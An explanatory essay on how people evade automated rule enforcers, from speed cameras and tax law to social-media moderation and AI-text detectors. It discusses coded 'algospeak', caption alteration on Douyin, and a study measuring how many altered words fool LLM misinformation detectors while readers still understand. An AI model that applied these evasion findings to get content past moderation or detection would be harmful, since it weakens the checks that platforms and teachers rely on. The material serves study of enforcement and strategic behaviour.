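# How people evade automated enforcers by learning how they interpret rules

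## How an automated enforcer interprets a norm

An automated enforcer is a computer system that decides whether conduct breaks a norm and triggers a sanction when it does. A speed camera linked to a fines office is a simple example, and the software that removes Facebook posts or suspends the accounts behind them is a far more complicated one. The people, firms and software agents whose conduct a norm governs (norm-subjects) rarely know how such a system works inside, but over time they learn from its decisions what triggers it. Some then obey the norm. Others change only what triggers the system, by respelling a word, restructuring a transaction, or trying variants until one gets through. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists have all studied this kind of evasion, and the same problem recurs in their work. Operators who widen the enforcer's criteria to catch evaders also catch people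 who did nothing wrong, but if they leave the criteria alone, the system passes more and more conduct that does not serve the norm's purpose.

Social media platforms run the largest enforcers of this kind. Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March that more advanced AI systems would take over much of the reviewing it had paid outside contractors to do. The systems are built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). Language models replaced roughly half of all requests for human review in 2025, and Meta planned to pass 90 percent for some types of content by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which cites the Financial Times. People still write the policies, train the models and make the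 final decision on appeals against disabled accounts, according to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026).

### Letter and purpose

A norm has a letter, which is what its words literally cover, and a purpose, which is what the norm is for. The usual example of a difference between the two is a ban on vehicles in a public park. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) observed that the ban plainly covers a car, but that it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled meaning, or nobody could communicate a rule. Around that core, he wrote, is a penumbra of debatable cases, where somebody has to take responsibility for deciding whether the word applies.

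Lon Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied with the example of a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, that some local patriots want to mount on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. In ordinary speech the truck is as much a vehicle as any car, but on its pedestal it makes no noise and runs nobody over. Fuller thought that cars had looked like an easy case only because everyone already knows, without stopping to think, roughly what the ban is for: quiet in the park, or the safety of people strolling there. Hart had already granted that some cases are hard, but Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, points out that Fuller was denying that words alone settle even the easy ones.

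Fuller's other, less famous example fits automated enforcement better. A statute fines anyone who sleeps in a railway station. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning nods off sitting upright. A second man settles down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but an officer arrests him before he falls asleep. Read literally, the statute applies to the passenger but not to the second man. If its purpose is to keep the benches free for travellers, it should apply to the second man and not to the passenger, so even a perfectly accurate sleep detector would decide both cases wrongly.

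Better drafting helps only up to a point. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart argued that any general norm, however smoothly it works in ordinary cases, will at some point leave its own application undetermined. He called this "open texture". It arises partly from language and partly because lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and so have not fully decided what they want. Whoever banned vehicles from the park chose quiet over cars but never considered a child's electric toy car, so someone has to make a fresh choice when one turns up. Hart also described a way of hiding that choice, by treating certain features of the plain case as necessary and sufficient in every later case, whatever else may be true of it. This makes the norm more predictable, although it settles future questions "in advance, but also in the dark". Software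 has to do something similar, since it needs a procedure that returns an answer for every input.

Lawmakers can choose how much of a norm's content to settle in advance. They settle the content of a rule, such as "drive under 50 km/h", before people act, but leave the content of a standard, such as "drive reasonably", to whoever judges the case afterwards. Hart's example of a standard is the duty to take due care, where people may learn only from a court, after the accident, what they were required to do. Rules let people know in advance what the law requires, while standards work better in situations nobody foresaw.

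Automation blurs the distinction between rules and standards. A ban on "harassment" is a standard on paper, but a trained system's numerical settings are fixed before anyone posts. In effect, its developers have turned the standard into a rule, one they have not published and often could not write down. People subject to the norm face the enforcer's reading of it, which consists of the features of conduct that the system treats as breaking the norm, whatever the norm's text or purpose.

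### Word lists, classifiers and language models

How far the reading departs from the norm depends on how the enforcer works. Imagine a platform that forbids posts which sell illegal drugs or encourage their use, and allows posts which discuss drugs in order to warn or inform. A nurse writes: "Lost a 19-year-old tonight. Fentanyl, two pills from a friend. If you use, don't use alone, and carry naloxone." (Naloxone is a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses.)

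The oldest kind of enforcer is a word list, a program that compares each post with a list of forbidden strings and acts on any match. If "fentanyl" is on the list, the program takes down the nurse's post and every news report on the subject, but leaves up a dealer's post that says "got the blues in, message me". This is the purest form of Hart's frozen meaning, because one feature of the plain case, the presence of a string, has become the whole test.

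OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the usual way to build a classifier. People collect thousands of examples, label them under a written policy, and train a model to reproduce the labels. The model is never given the policy as input. It learns what the posts labelled as violations have in common and what distinguishes them from the rest. It gives each new post a score, and the system acts if the score reaches a threshold set by the operator. Suppose the nurse's post scores 0.6, because "fentanyl" and "two pills" appear mostly in posts that reviewers removed and "naloxone" mostly in posts that they kept. The system removes the post if the threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8.

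Hart illustrates teaching by example with a father who bares his head on entering a church and tells his son that this is the right way to behave. The boy has to work out which details matter, such as which hand to use or how slowly to move. He manages because he knows the sort of thing adults care about in church. A classifier has no such background beyond its training, so it can come to rely on a detail as irrelevant as which hand the father used. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, review earlier studies in which hate-speech classifiers relied on the mere mention of an identity group, had difficulty with counter-speech (posts that answer abuse), or gave disproportionate scores to dialect. A classifier could misjudge a nurse's warning about a drug in the same way, since the warning shares much of its vocabulary with an advertisement for the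 drug. When the platform changes its policy, the developers may also need new labels and another round of training before the classifier reflects the change.

A language model can take the written policy as an input. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard receives a policy and a piece of content and returns a decision with its reasoning. Operators may supply the policy alone or add examples of forbidden and permitted posts, as *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) describes in detail. Given the clause that allows warnings, such a model will probably leave the nurse's post up. But "encourage" also has an open texture, and "if you use, don't use alone" falls within its penumbra. One reader takes it for advice that saves lives, another for acceptance of drug use. The decision may then depend on how the policy is phrased. *Case as Judge* (2026) reports that even minor changes in a policy's wording or presentation can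 alter a model's decision about the same content. The language model is much closer to the letter of the norm than the classifier is. Whether it is also closer to the purpose depends on how much of that purpose the policy states and on what the model learned in training.

Operators combine these methods in practice, largely because of cost. OpenAI says its policy-reading models are slow and expensive to run on everything, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform them. Internally, it uses small, fast classifiers to choose which content a reasoning model examines. Meta staff told the Guardian that the company mixes language models with older filtering and classifying algorithms, according to Arab48's *موظفون في "ميتا" يحذّرون من توسّع حذف المحتوى السياسي بالذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026). Meta's language models also learn from human reviewers' past decisions,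 The Decoder reports, so they depend on examples as well as written policy. A system like OpenAI's helps the nurse, because the language model would probably clear the post after the classifier selected it, but it doesn't catch the dealer if the classifier never selects "got the blues in".

### The two errors

An enforcer can punish conduct that the norm permits (a false positive) or miss conduct that the norm forbids (a false negative). It makes the first error if it punishes Fuller's dozing passenger, and the second if it misses the man with the blanket.

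With a given model, an operator can usually reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the task as estimating the probability that content *C* violates policy *P*, then applying a threshold *τ*. Lowering *τ* catches more dealers but also flags more nurses. To reduce both errors, the operator needs scores that separate the two groups better, which extra information does not always provide. Mazzoni and Failla gave two models, Jev and Laya, the most similar past decisions alongside each new post. Jev generally became better at telling harmful content from harmless. With Laya, the past decisions often changed how frequently the model flagged posts, as moving the threshold would, without making it any better at telling the two kinds of content apart.

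Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision, the share of enforcement actions that were correct, at around 91 percent on Facebook and 92 percent on Instagram at the end of June. Roughly one action in eleven on Facebook was therefore a mistake. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the company wrongly removed less than 0.1 percent of all content posted in an earlier quarter. The two figures are compatible because the first is based only on content Meta acted against, while the second is based on all content. People post hundreds of billions of items a quarter, so even a rate below 0.1 percent could mean hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

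For the opposite error, Meta reports prevalence, its estimate of how much of what people view breaks its policies. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11 percent at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08 percent by mid-2026, which Meta credits to language models. These numbers need some care because they depend on someone's judgment of what breaks the policies. When Meta changed how it trained its reviewers in late 2025, the prevalence of nudity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent, which Meta attributed to the reviewers' new labels.

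Meta says that in its tests, its new moderation systems make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. Employees quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) say that the systems miss nuance, particularly outside English, and often take down posts that should stay. Both accounts could be accurate, because an average over all content can improve while results in a particular language are poor.

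### Why a machine's reading is easier to learn

Human officials make both errors too, and they interpret rules in their own ways. But a driver who talks her way out of a fine has learnt only about one officer on one evening. The next officer may be stricter, or the same one may be in a worse mood.

A word list produces the same result for the same post every time until someone edits the list, and a classifier normally does so until someone retrains it or moves the threshold. Meta presents consistency across billions of pieces of content as a benefit of automation, and it does benefit most users, because similar posts are treated alike. But it also means that what one person learns about the system will probably hold for the next person. Users also have many decisions to learn from, since a platform's software can judge posts by the million, while an inspector visits a few premises a week,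 and they can compare which posts were removed and which were left up. They can also test what they learn quickly, because someone whose post vanishes within seconds can have a reworded version up a minute later, whereas a taxpayer may wait years for a court to rule on a scheme.

Language models are sensitive to phrasing, so a small revision of the policy can shift decisions in ways nobody intended, and lessons people learnt under the old version may stop working. But *Case as Judge* notes that the models are also sensitive to the length of the input and to where the relevant information sits in it. The person who writes a post has some control over both. The enforcer's complexity also protects it less than one might expect. Arab48 reports that a Meta employee described thousands of constantly changing variables behind the ranking and classification of posts, so many that some decisions are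 extremely hard to explain. People don't need the explanation if they know which version of a post got through, and they have several ways of finding that out.

Once people learn what an automated enforcer treats as a sign of wrongdoing, that sign starts to become less reliable. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, described the general problem in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy. Central bankers had tried to steer the economy using statistical relationships involving the money supply, and the relationships had broken down. Goodhart remarked that an observed regularity tends to collapse once someone tries to use it for control. In 1997 the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing about the auditing of British universities, gave Goodhart's law the wording that most people now quote: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. In enforcement,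 this happens because people change their behaviour to affect the measure, which computer scientists have since modelled as a game. The word "fentanyl" may be a fair sign of drug dealing while dealers are unaware that a filter looks for it. When they find out, they stop using the word, but nurses, who have no reason to think about filters, go on using it.

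## What counts as evasion

A dealer who stops writing "fentanyl" because a filter looks for the word, but continues to sell fentanyl, is evading the filter. His behavior meets the three necessary conditions for evasion: he has a belief about how the enforcer interprets the rule, he changes what he does because of that belief, and he continues the conduct that the enforcer would otherwise have penalized.

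Evasion requires a belief about the enforcer. Suppose a road has a limit of 50 km/h and a single speed camera, beside a bridge. A driver who knows about the camera slows down for the bridge and then goes back up to 80, so she is evading it. A second driver also does 80 and slows down for the bridge, but only because the road narrows there, and has never thought about the camera. The camera records the same speed for both, but only the first driver is evading it. If evasion did not require a belief about the enforcer, everyone the camera missed would be an evader, and "evasion" would just mean "false negative".

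A third driver knows that the lane to his house has no cameras and speeds along it, as he did long before the camera by the bridge went up. He benefits from a gap in enforcement, but he isn't evading the camera because he didn't change his behavior to avoid it. He would be evading it if he had switched to the lane to get away from it. The legal scholars Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, give a similar example of smugglers who choose routes without checkpoints.

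A fourth driver hears about the camera and keeps to 50 the whole way. She has changed her driving because of what she believes about the enforcer, but she has stopped speeding, so the camera has deterred her as intended. Buell (2011), in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, makes the same distinction. People who change their conduct to avoid a penalty are sometimes simply deterred, but the law has failed if their new conduct goes against its aims as much as the old conduct did.

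Buell thinks the law should identify evaders by examining their state of mind. Bambauer and Zarsky exclude accidents and confusion but count any knowing attempt to change how an algorithm measures someone, whatever the motive. A camera cannot examine a driver's state of mind because it has only a number, which is the same for both drivers.

### Gaming a measure and improving what it measures

The third condition needs care because an evader always gives something up. The driver slows down at the bridge, where the camera measures her speed, but she keeps speeding everywhere else, which the camera is there to prevent. Bambauer and Zarsky use the term "key characteristic" for the quality a decision-maker really wants to know about. They define gaming as a purposeful change that alters the algorithm's estimate of that quality without altering the quality itself. In their example, a program judges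 people's health from their food purchases and fitness trackers. Someone who starts exercising and eating vegetables improves both their score and their health, while someone who buys carrots without eating them and straps the tracker to the dog improves only the score. Gaming is broader than evasion because people also game systems to win rewards, as when they take a crash course for a university entrance test.

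Computer scientists study the same behaviour under the name of strategic classification. The classical models, according to *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026), assumed that people who change their measured features never change the truth about themselves, so all adaptation was gaming by assumption. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, separated the two. They write *Y* for the truth about a person and *Ŷ* for the classifier's verdict. Gaming changes *Ŷ* but not *Y*, while improvement changes both. For a whole population, they define the improvement that a classifier *f* brings about as

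*I(f)* = E[*Y* after people adapt to *f*] − E[*Y*],

the average change in the truth. If it is positive, the classifier encourages improvement, and otherwise it encourages gaming.

Suppose a software company's hiring program favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects, and applicants respond by contributing more. If contributing makes people better engineers, they have improved. But if good engineers merely tend to contribute, the extra contributions raise applicants' scores without making them more skilled. Applicants behave the same way in both cases, so an observer can't tell gaming from improvement without knowing whether contributing causes skill. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a classifier to encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out such causal relationships.

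Whether a measure produces evaders also depends partly on how easily people can fake what it measures. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, consider a student who can study, cheat on the test or copy homework, and a teacher who sees only the test and homework marks. Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to each mark, while an hour of cheating adds 3 to the test and an hour of copying adds 3 to the homework. If only the test counts, cheating raises the grade more than study does. If both marks count equally, an hour of study is worth 4 points and an hour of cheating or copying only 3, so the student studies. But if cheating and copying each added 5 points an hour, the student could divide the hour between them and gain 2.5 on both marks. That beats study on each mark, so no weighting of the two could make study the better choice.

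People can also partly comply with a rule and partly evade it. A driver who slows from 80 to 60 on the open road, and to 50 at the camera, is partly deterred and partly evading. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) models people who game and improve at the same time, when a classifier receives only the features they report.

### Violation, compliance and silence

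In *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), the sociologist of law Doreen McBarnet draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators to distinguish four ways of responding to a tax bill. Some people pay willingly (committed compliance) and some pay while complaining (capitulative compliance). Others invent expenses, work for undeclared cash or carry a suitcase of it out of the country (non-compliance). Those who can afford it may have lawyers repackage their affairs so that the tax arguably doesn't apply (creative compliance). McBarnet says that creative compliance escapes the law's intended impact just as non-compliance does. People who practice it treat the law as material to work on rather than a policy to carry out. *Evading international law* (2017) argues that even the most sophisticated typologies of compliance overlook this kind of conduct, which looks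 like genuine compliance but can have the effect of a violation.

The first two groups are not evading. A driver who keeps to 50 but resents the camera has complied as fully as one who approves of it. Creative compliance is evasion when the enforcer applies the norm literally. Some non-compliance is also evasion. A taxpayer who invents expenses is evading because they rely on the tax office to believe them, whereas a driver who passes the camera at 80 and accepts the fine is violating the norm openly.

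"Evasion" here covers both invented expenses and clever restructuring. Tax lawyers would object, because they use the word only for what is illegal and call the legal kind "avoidance", a line that the tax scholar Allison Christians wants the law itself to draw. The difference is real, since the open schemes in *Circumvention of Law and the Hidden Logic Behind It* (2023) require no misrepresentation and break no law. But an automated enforcer often passes both kinds because neither shows the features it looks for. The wider sense is therefore more useful for describing what happens to such a system, provided that nobody takes it as a verdict on the people involved.

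Self-censorship also differs from evasion, because the person gives up the thing itself, which the norm often permitted. Danish Sait, a comedian in Bengaluru, filmed an episode of his YouTube series in a gun shop but never uploaded it, the Hindustan Times reports, after friends warned that the platform might take down the video or the whole channel. TikTok removed several videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein by Alex Pearlman, an American comedian, in one day, according to BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025). Pearlman kept making them but began to call Epstein "the Island Man", though he says much of his audience won't know who he means. He also noticed that fewer well-known accounts were talking about Epstein directly. Anyone who dropped the subject for fear of the system was self-censoring, whereas Pearlman was evading it. An interview published by the University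 of Illinois uses "linguistic self-censorship" more broadly, to include avoiding particular words.

### Evading a norm and evading a misreading

McBarnet's scheme has no obvious place for people who comply with a norm but still have to get past its enforcer. Tanaya Narendra, an embryologist who makes videos about sexual health, seems to be one of them. By her account in the Hindustan Times, Meta flagged a handful of her videos for sexual content and told her two years ago that it would stop recommending her account to people who did not already follow it. She did not want to spend time on appeals, so she changed her vocabulary, and her subtitles now spell sex "seggs". She meets the three conditions for evasion as fully as the dealer who evades the drug filter: she has a belief about the system, has changed her wording because of it, and still teaches the material it penalised.

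The dealer keeps doing something the norm forbids, so he evades the norm itself, and the enforcer's failure to catch him is a false negative. If Meta's rule targets explicit material and allows medical teaching, Narendra keeps doing something the norm permits, and she escapes only a false positive. If Meta had instead decided to keep all talk of sex out of strangers' feeds, however educational, she would be evading the norm, even if the norm were foolish and she were justified in evading it.

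Operators occasionally acknowledge that their enforcement was wrong. TikTok penalised a video by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact and rejected its appeal, then reinstated the video in April 2026 and attributed the penalty to a moderation error, according to Full Fact's *Why is TikTok penalising content designed to highlight misinformation?* If the charity had got a re-edited version past the system before then, it would have been evading what TikTok later came to regard as a misreading.

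Students who write their own essays are in Narendra's position. Ailsa Ostovitz, a 17-year-old in Maryland, lost marks after a detection program gave a 30.76 percent probability that she had used AI on an assignment about music. Her mother says the teacher, after meeting her, no longer believed Ostovitz had used AI. Ostovitz now runs her homework through several detectors and rewrites the sentences they flag, which adds about half an hour to each assignment, according to NPR's *Teachers are using software to see if students used AI* (2025). A writer for Techdirt (2026) describes a detector that rated a child's essay 18 percent AI-written. The score fell to zero after the child replaced one word, "devoid", with "without".

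In Miller and colleagues' terms this is gaming, because it changed the score without changing who wrote the essay. By the same test, it is also gaming when another student has a chatbot write the essay and runs the result through a "humanizer", a program meant to make such text look human. Telling the two students apart requires knowing who wrote each essay, which is what the detector got wrong about Ostovitz. The detector cannot tell them apart afterwards either, because it passes both essays.

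A firm that restructures pay is harder to classify. National insurance is a British charge on wages that employers and employees both pay. McBarnet describes how financial firms escaped it by paying part of people's salaries in shares, which staff could immediately turn into cash. When lawmakers extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, firms switched to fine wine. These firms clearly meet the three conditions, but what they escaped depends on whether we follow the law's letter or its purpose. Wine was exempt under the letter of the law, so an official who charged it would have misread the law. But the law's purpose was presumably to charge what people earn, which would include wine they received as pay.

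McBarnet calls creative compliance "only a claim" until a court has ruled on it, and says the claim often succeeds because nobody contests it. But she defines creative compliance by the law's intended impact, and by that test the firms evaded the norm. Evasion seems the better description of giving employees wine they could convert straight into money.

In *Constructing Compliance*, Picciotto (2004) objects that this way of talking assumes everyone agrees about what the rules require. He asked half a dozen people at a tax research centre what employees may deduct from their income, in what he admits was an unscientific survey, and their answers differed significantly. People who consider themselves compliant may therefore look like avoiders to an official. The belief condition excludes the most innocent of them, because a taxpayer who misunderstands the deduction rule is acting on a belief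 about what he owes, not about what the tax office will miss.

The case of Sir William Vestey is harder to classify. His family's food business moved its headquarters to Argentina in 1915 to avoid British wartime tax rates on its worldwide profits. Vestey told a royal commission that he wanted only to be taxed the same as foreign competitors, such as the Chicago beef companies that sold heavily in Britain and paid almost no tax there. Whether he escaped the norm or only a bad interpretation of it depends on what British income tax was for. In a dispute like that, each side will describe the evasion in the way that suits it.

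### Evading a ban that does not exist

During the 2025 protests in Los Angeles against immigration raids, many people called the protests a "music festival" in their posts because they believed that platforms would suppress the news. The linguist Adam Aleksic found no evidence of suppression, BBC News reports, and says that TikTok generally allows coverage of protests. The posters attempted evasion, since they changed their wording to avoid enforcement and kept their subject, but they had nothing to evade because the platforms would not have penalized that subject. Coded words are therefore poor evidence of what a platform forbids.

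*Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) allows for such people by modelling agents who may not fully understand the classifier they face. The Los Angeles case suggests why their mistakes persist. According to Aleksic, viewers engaged with the "music festival" videos because they enjoyed being in on the code. Those videos therefore did better than plain ones about the protests, which convinced people that the censorship was real. The posters were not evading enforcement, because there was no sanction to escape. Bambauer and Zarsky would probably still say that they gamed the recommendation system, since their definition includes people whose plan fails but who change the outcome in another way.

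Narendra's case is slightly uncertain in the same way. Meta did flag her videos, but it denies having a list of banned words, so the spelling may not be why the later ones get through. The people involved often cannot tell either. Ariana Jasmine Afshar, an activist who posted one of the "music festival" videos, told BBC News she had "no clue" whether coded language had made a difference to that one, though she is certain it has helped her at other times.

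## Coded language

Narendra's "seggs" and the Los Angeles protesters' "music festival" are examples of algospeak, wording that people alter so that other people will understand it but automated moderation will not recognize it. Taylor Lorenz described the practice in an April 2022 Washington Post article, which Language Log's *Algospeak* quotes. Her examples included "unalive" for "dead" and "SA" for "sexual assault".

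In *How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed*, an interview with Yates (2024), the anthropologist Kendra Calhoun explains that people create coded expressions by changing a word's spelling, sound or meaning. "Ghey" is a respelling of "gay", and the corn emoji means "porn" because the two words rhyme. Some TikTok users who thought it risky to mention race replaced "white" with an emoji of a white object, such as a tooth or a toilet roll, or wrote "blank google doc" for a white person. Calhoun says users are unlikely to run out of white objects to use as substitutes.

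### Two audiences

People who write in coded language have two audiences and want only one of them to understand. In *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) apply a theory from the psychologist Herbert Clark, who distinguished the people a speaker addresses from bystanders who overhear. In algospeak, the addressees are human and the bystander is a machine. Traditional cryptography instead shuts out human eavesdroppers and produces text that machines can process easily.

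Cryptography relies on a key that the sender and receiver share. Someone posting to strangers can't hand out a key, so they rely on what their readers already know, which Clark called common ground. "Seggs" requires very little of it, because anyone who reads it aloud will hear what it means. "Le dollar bean" requires much more, because a reader who doesn't know the joke has to guess. It began as "le$bean", a respelling of "lesbian" that TikTok's text-to-speech feature mispronounced. A lesbian couple's video made the mistake popular, and many lesbian users adopted it as a name for themselves.

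Erika Marzano, audience development manager at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. Her team puts symbols, numbers and asterisks into sensitive words. It avoids substitute words because Deutsche Welle publishes in 32 languages, and a euphemism may make sense only in one language, culture or group.

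Individual creators make similar compromises. *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok* (Klug, Steen and Yurechko, 2023) draws on interviews from the summer of 2022 with 19 TikTok creators in the United States, Britain and Canada, who had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. TikTok had cited most of them for violations, in every case over material the researchers considered harmless. One book reviewer used an emoji when discussing fictional murders. Several said their audiences found the code funny, but other creators resented having to use it. One complained of spending more time dodging the "little community guidelines bot" than making anything genuine or helpful. Some thought TikTok's software could already recognise the common respellings, so they had switched to emojis and gestures. One doubted that a system would ever block a man for widening his eyes and nodding at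 the camera. The researchers chose creators who used algospeak, so the interviews can show why people use it but not how common it is.

Common ground also grows as an expression spreads. In WILL's *From cool to selfie to slay, linguist's book explores evolution of language*, the linguist Adam Aleksic cites the word "unalive". For the thirtieth anniversary of Kurt Cobain's suicide, a Seattle museum wrote that the singer had "unalived himself", and schoolchildren now write essays about Hamlet contemplating unaliving himself. A word that familiar hides very little, since the developers of moderation systems know it too.

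### Measuring the trade-off

The more heavily someone alters a message, the better it hides from a machine, but the fewer people can follow it. Fillies and colleagues write *U(d)* for the share of readers who recover the meaning when the writer alters the text by an amount *d*, and *D(d)* for the probability that a detector flags it. They expect understanding to fall along an S-shaped curve:

*U(d)* ≈ 1 / (1 + e^(*α*(*d* − *β*)))

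Here *α* determines how steeply understanding falls, and *β* is the amount of alteration at which half the readers still understand. A community with more common ground has a larger *β*. The writer's best choice is the *d* that maximises *U(d)* × (1 − *D(d)*), the share of readers who understand multiplied by the chance that the post gets through.

Suppose that with one altered word, 90 percent of readers understand a post and the detector has an 80 percent chance of flagging it. The expected share of readers who receive and understand the post is then 0.9 × 0.2, or 18 percent. With two altered words, 70 percent understand and the chance of detection is 40 percent, so the share rises to 42 percent. With three, the chance of detection drops to 10 percent, but only 30 percent understand, so the share falls to 27 percent. Of the three options, altering two words works best for the writer.

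Fillies and colleagues define a text's threshold as the smallest alteration at which fewer than half the readers recover the meaning. In the example, the threshold is three altered words. They call the average threshold over many texts "majority understandable modulation". Beyond it, algospeak becomes a code for insiders. They expect the best choice to be just below the threshold, as it is in the example.

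To test these ideas, the researchers wrote 20 short sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and had a language model pick the six words in each that mattered most to its classification. A researcher then altered each sentence using seven strategies at five levels, from about 10 to about 50 percent of the words, which produced 700 items. For example, the emoji version of a false sentence about masks starving the brain of oxygen replaces "brain" and "die" first, then "oxygen", "mask" and "wear".

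Seven language models then took two tests. In the detection test, each model judged whether a sentence contained misinformation. In the understanding test, it tried to restore the altered words, and Fillies and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was at least 95 percent similar to the original. The models stood in for human readers, who took neither test. As the alterations increased, detection declined significantly in 42 of the 49 combinations of model and strategy, and understanding declined significantly in 33.

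The paper gives the most detail on GPT-4o mini. The figures below come from fitted curves, and "more than 5" means the model did not reach the halfway point within the five levels tested.

| Strategy | Altered words at which the model misses half the misinformation | Altered words at which understanding falls to half |
|---|---|---|
| Code words | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Emojis | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Paraphrase | 4.4 | 0.8 |
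| Abbreviations | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| Respelling into another word | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| Similar-sounding spelling | more than 5 | more than 5 |
| Respelling into a non-word | more than 5 | more than 5 |

An appendix to the paper gives 3.7 instead of 2.7 for detecting code words. The threshold's name can be confusing because the paper defines it by what readers understand but also uses it for the point at which most models stop detecting misinformation.

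To evade a detector, a writer has to alter enough words to fool it but few enough that readers can still follow. Within the tested range, only respelling a word as another word achieves this, and the margin is less than half a word. Code words fool the detector soonest, but the stand-in reader is lost after a single one. Both the reader and the detector cope well with simple misspellings such as "Kovit" for "Covid". Taken literally, the results suggest that algospeak should hardly ever work.

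It probably works better than that, because the understanding test is a poor substitute for human readers. A person can understand a paraphrase without being able to say which words it replaced, but the test would count that as a failure. The models also lacked the background knowledge that a particular community shares. Viewers who had followed the Los Angeles protests were likely to know what "music festival" meant, while a model given the phrase in a single sentence would have had little context for interpreting it. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with people are still needed. The seven models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may decode more. The direction of the effect is more certain than any of the thresholds.

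### Altered captions in Chinese videos

Some creators disguise words from software without making them much harder for people to understand. Chinese film-recap videos retell a film's plot in captioned narration. In one about *The Hobbit*, the caption replaces the second character of the word for "elf" with the letter L. Creators typically alter only the caption, so viewers with the sound on still hear the whole word. Altering the caption protects creators only if the platform's software checks the text and not the audio.

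Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, examined 200,913 of these videos from 96 YouTube channels. Seventy-three of the channels also had accounts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, where they usually had far more followers, so Zhao thinks the creators wrote the captions with Douyin in mind. The captions are embedded in the video image, so a creator who uploads the same file to several platforms takes the altered wording to all of them. The strictest platform can therefore influence what people read on the others.

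Software extracted the captions, and a language model flagged words the creators might have altered. Zhao checked these by hand and compiled a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms. The study counts only cases in which Latin letters replace Chinese characters, usually in Pinyin, the standard romanisation of Chinese. It leaves out emojis, skipped characters and euphemisms such as "Uncle Hat" for the police, so its figures are a lower bound.

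About 80 percent of the channels and 15 percent of the videos contained altered words. In roughly 30 percent of the channels, creators altered more than a tenth of all occurrences of the words in the dictionary. The rates varied by channel and topic.

| Topic | Altered occurrences | Share of all occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| Killing | 20,802 | 5.51% |
| Poison and drugs | 4,693 | 4.25% |
| Weapons | 6,022 | 3.47% |
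| Death | 18,097 | 3.23% |
| Police | 8,391 | 3.18% |
| Ghosts | 3,353 | 3.10% |
| Luxury | 1,898 | 2.83% |
| Sex | 1,586 | 2.65% |
| Blood | 3,495 | 2.44% |
| Superlatives and absolutes | 10,082 | 1.79% |
| The state | 1,599 | 1.76% |
| Crime | 3,241 | 1.51% |
| Medicine | 1,046 | 1.18% |
| Other | 2,783 | 1.13% |
| Money | 2,677 | 1.10% |

Even words about killing appeared in plain form more than 94 percent of the time, which suggests that Douyin did not simply ban them. But Zhao collected the videos from YouTube and could not check which ones Douyin had restricted.

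China's advertising law prohibits absolute claims such as "the best" or "the first", and the authorities have penalised many online merchants for making them. Creators of film recaps seem to have extended the rule to storytelling, altering "first" even when it refers only to the first person to die. They also alter "last", perhaps because the Chinese word contains the character for "most".

Creators can also paste a script into a commercial checker, which flags words that might cause trouble. Zhao restored the original wording of a 5 percent sample of the captions and ran it through two checkers, Cizhua and Check51. Together they flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered. Cizhua also flagged 947 terms that creators had left alone, and Check51 flagged 3,116. Cizhua's most common reason was uncivilised or violent language, while Check51's was a possible breach of the advertising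 law or a resemblance to earlier penalty cases. Zhao uses the checkers as a guide to what creators believe, but they are a weak guide if they miss almost two-thirds of the words creators alter. The companies that sell them also have a commercial reason to exaggerate the danger.

In a statistical model of 142,036 videos, those with an advertisement built into the narration had an alteration rate 1.26 percentage points lower than the rest. For the 189 most frequently altered terms, the rate was 3.11 points lower. (Zhao calls the second figure an increase in one sentence, but the coefficient is negative.) Zhao had expected creators with advertising deals to be more cautious, since they have more to lose. The numbers of followers and likes had no significant effect.

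In videos with advertisements, creators altered fewer words about drugs (2.6 percent, against 5.4 percent in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day) and the police (1.3 against 3.3). They altered more superlatives (3.0 against 2.2) and more words about blood (3.4 against 2.9). The increase for superlatives makes sense, because the law does apply to advertisements. Zhao cannot explain why creators altered fewer words about drugs and the police, and only 498 videos contained an advertisement.

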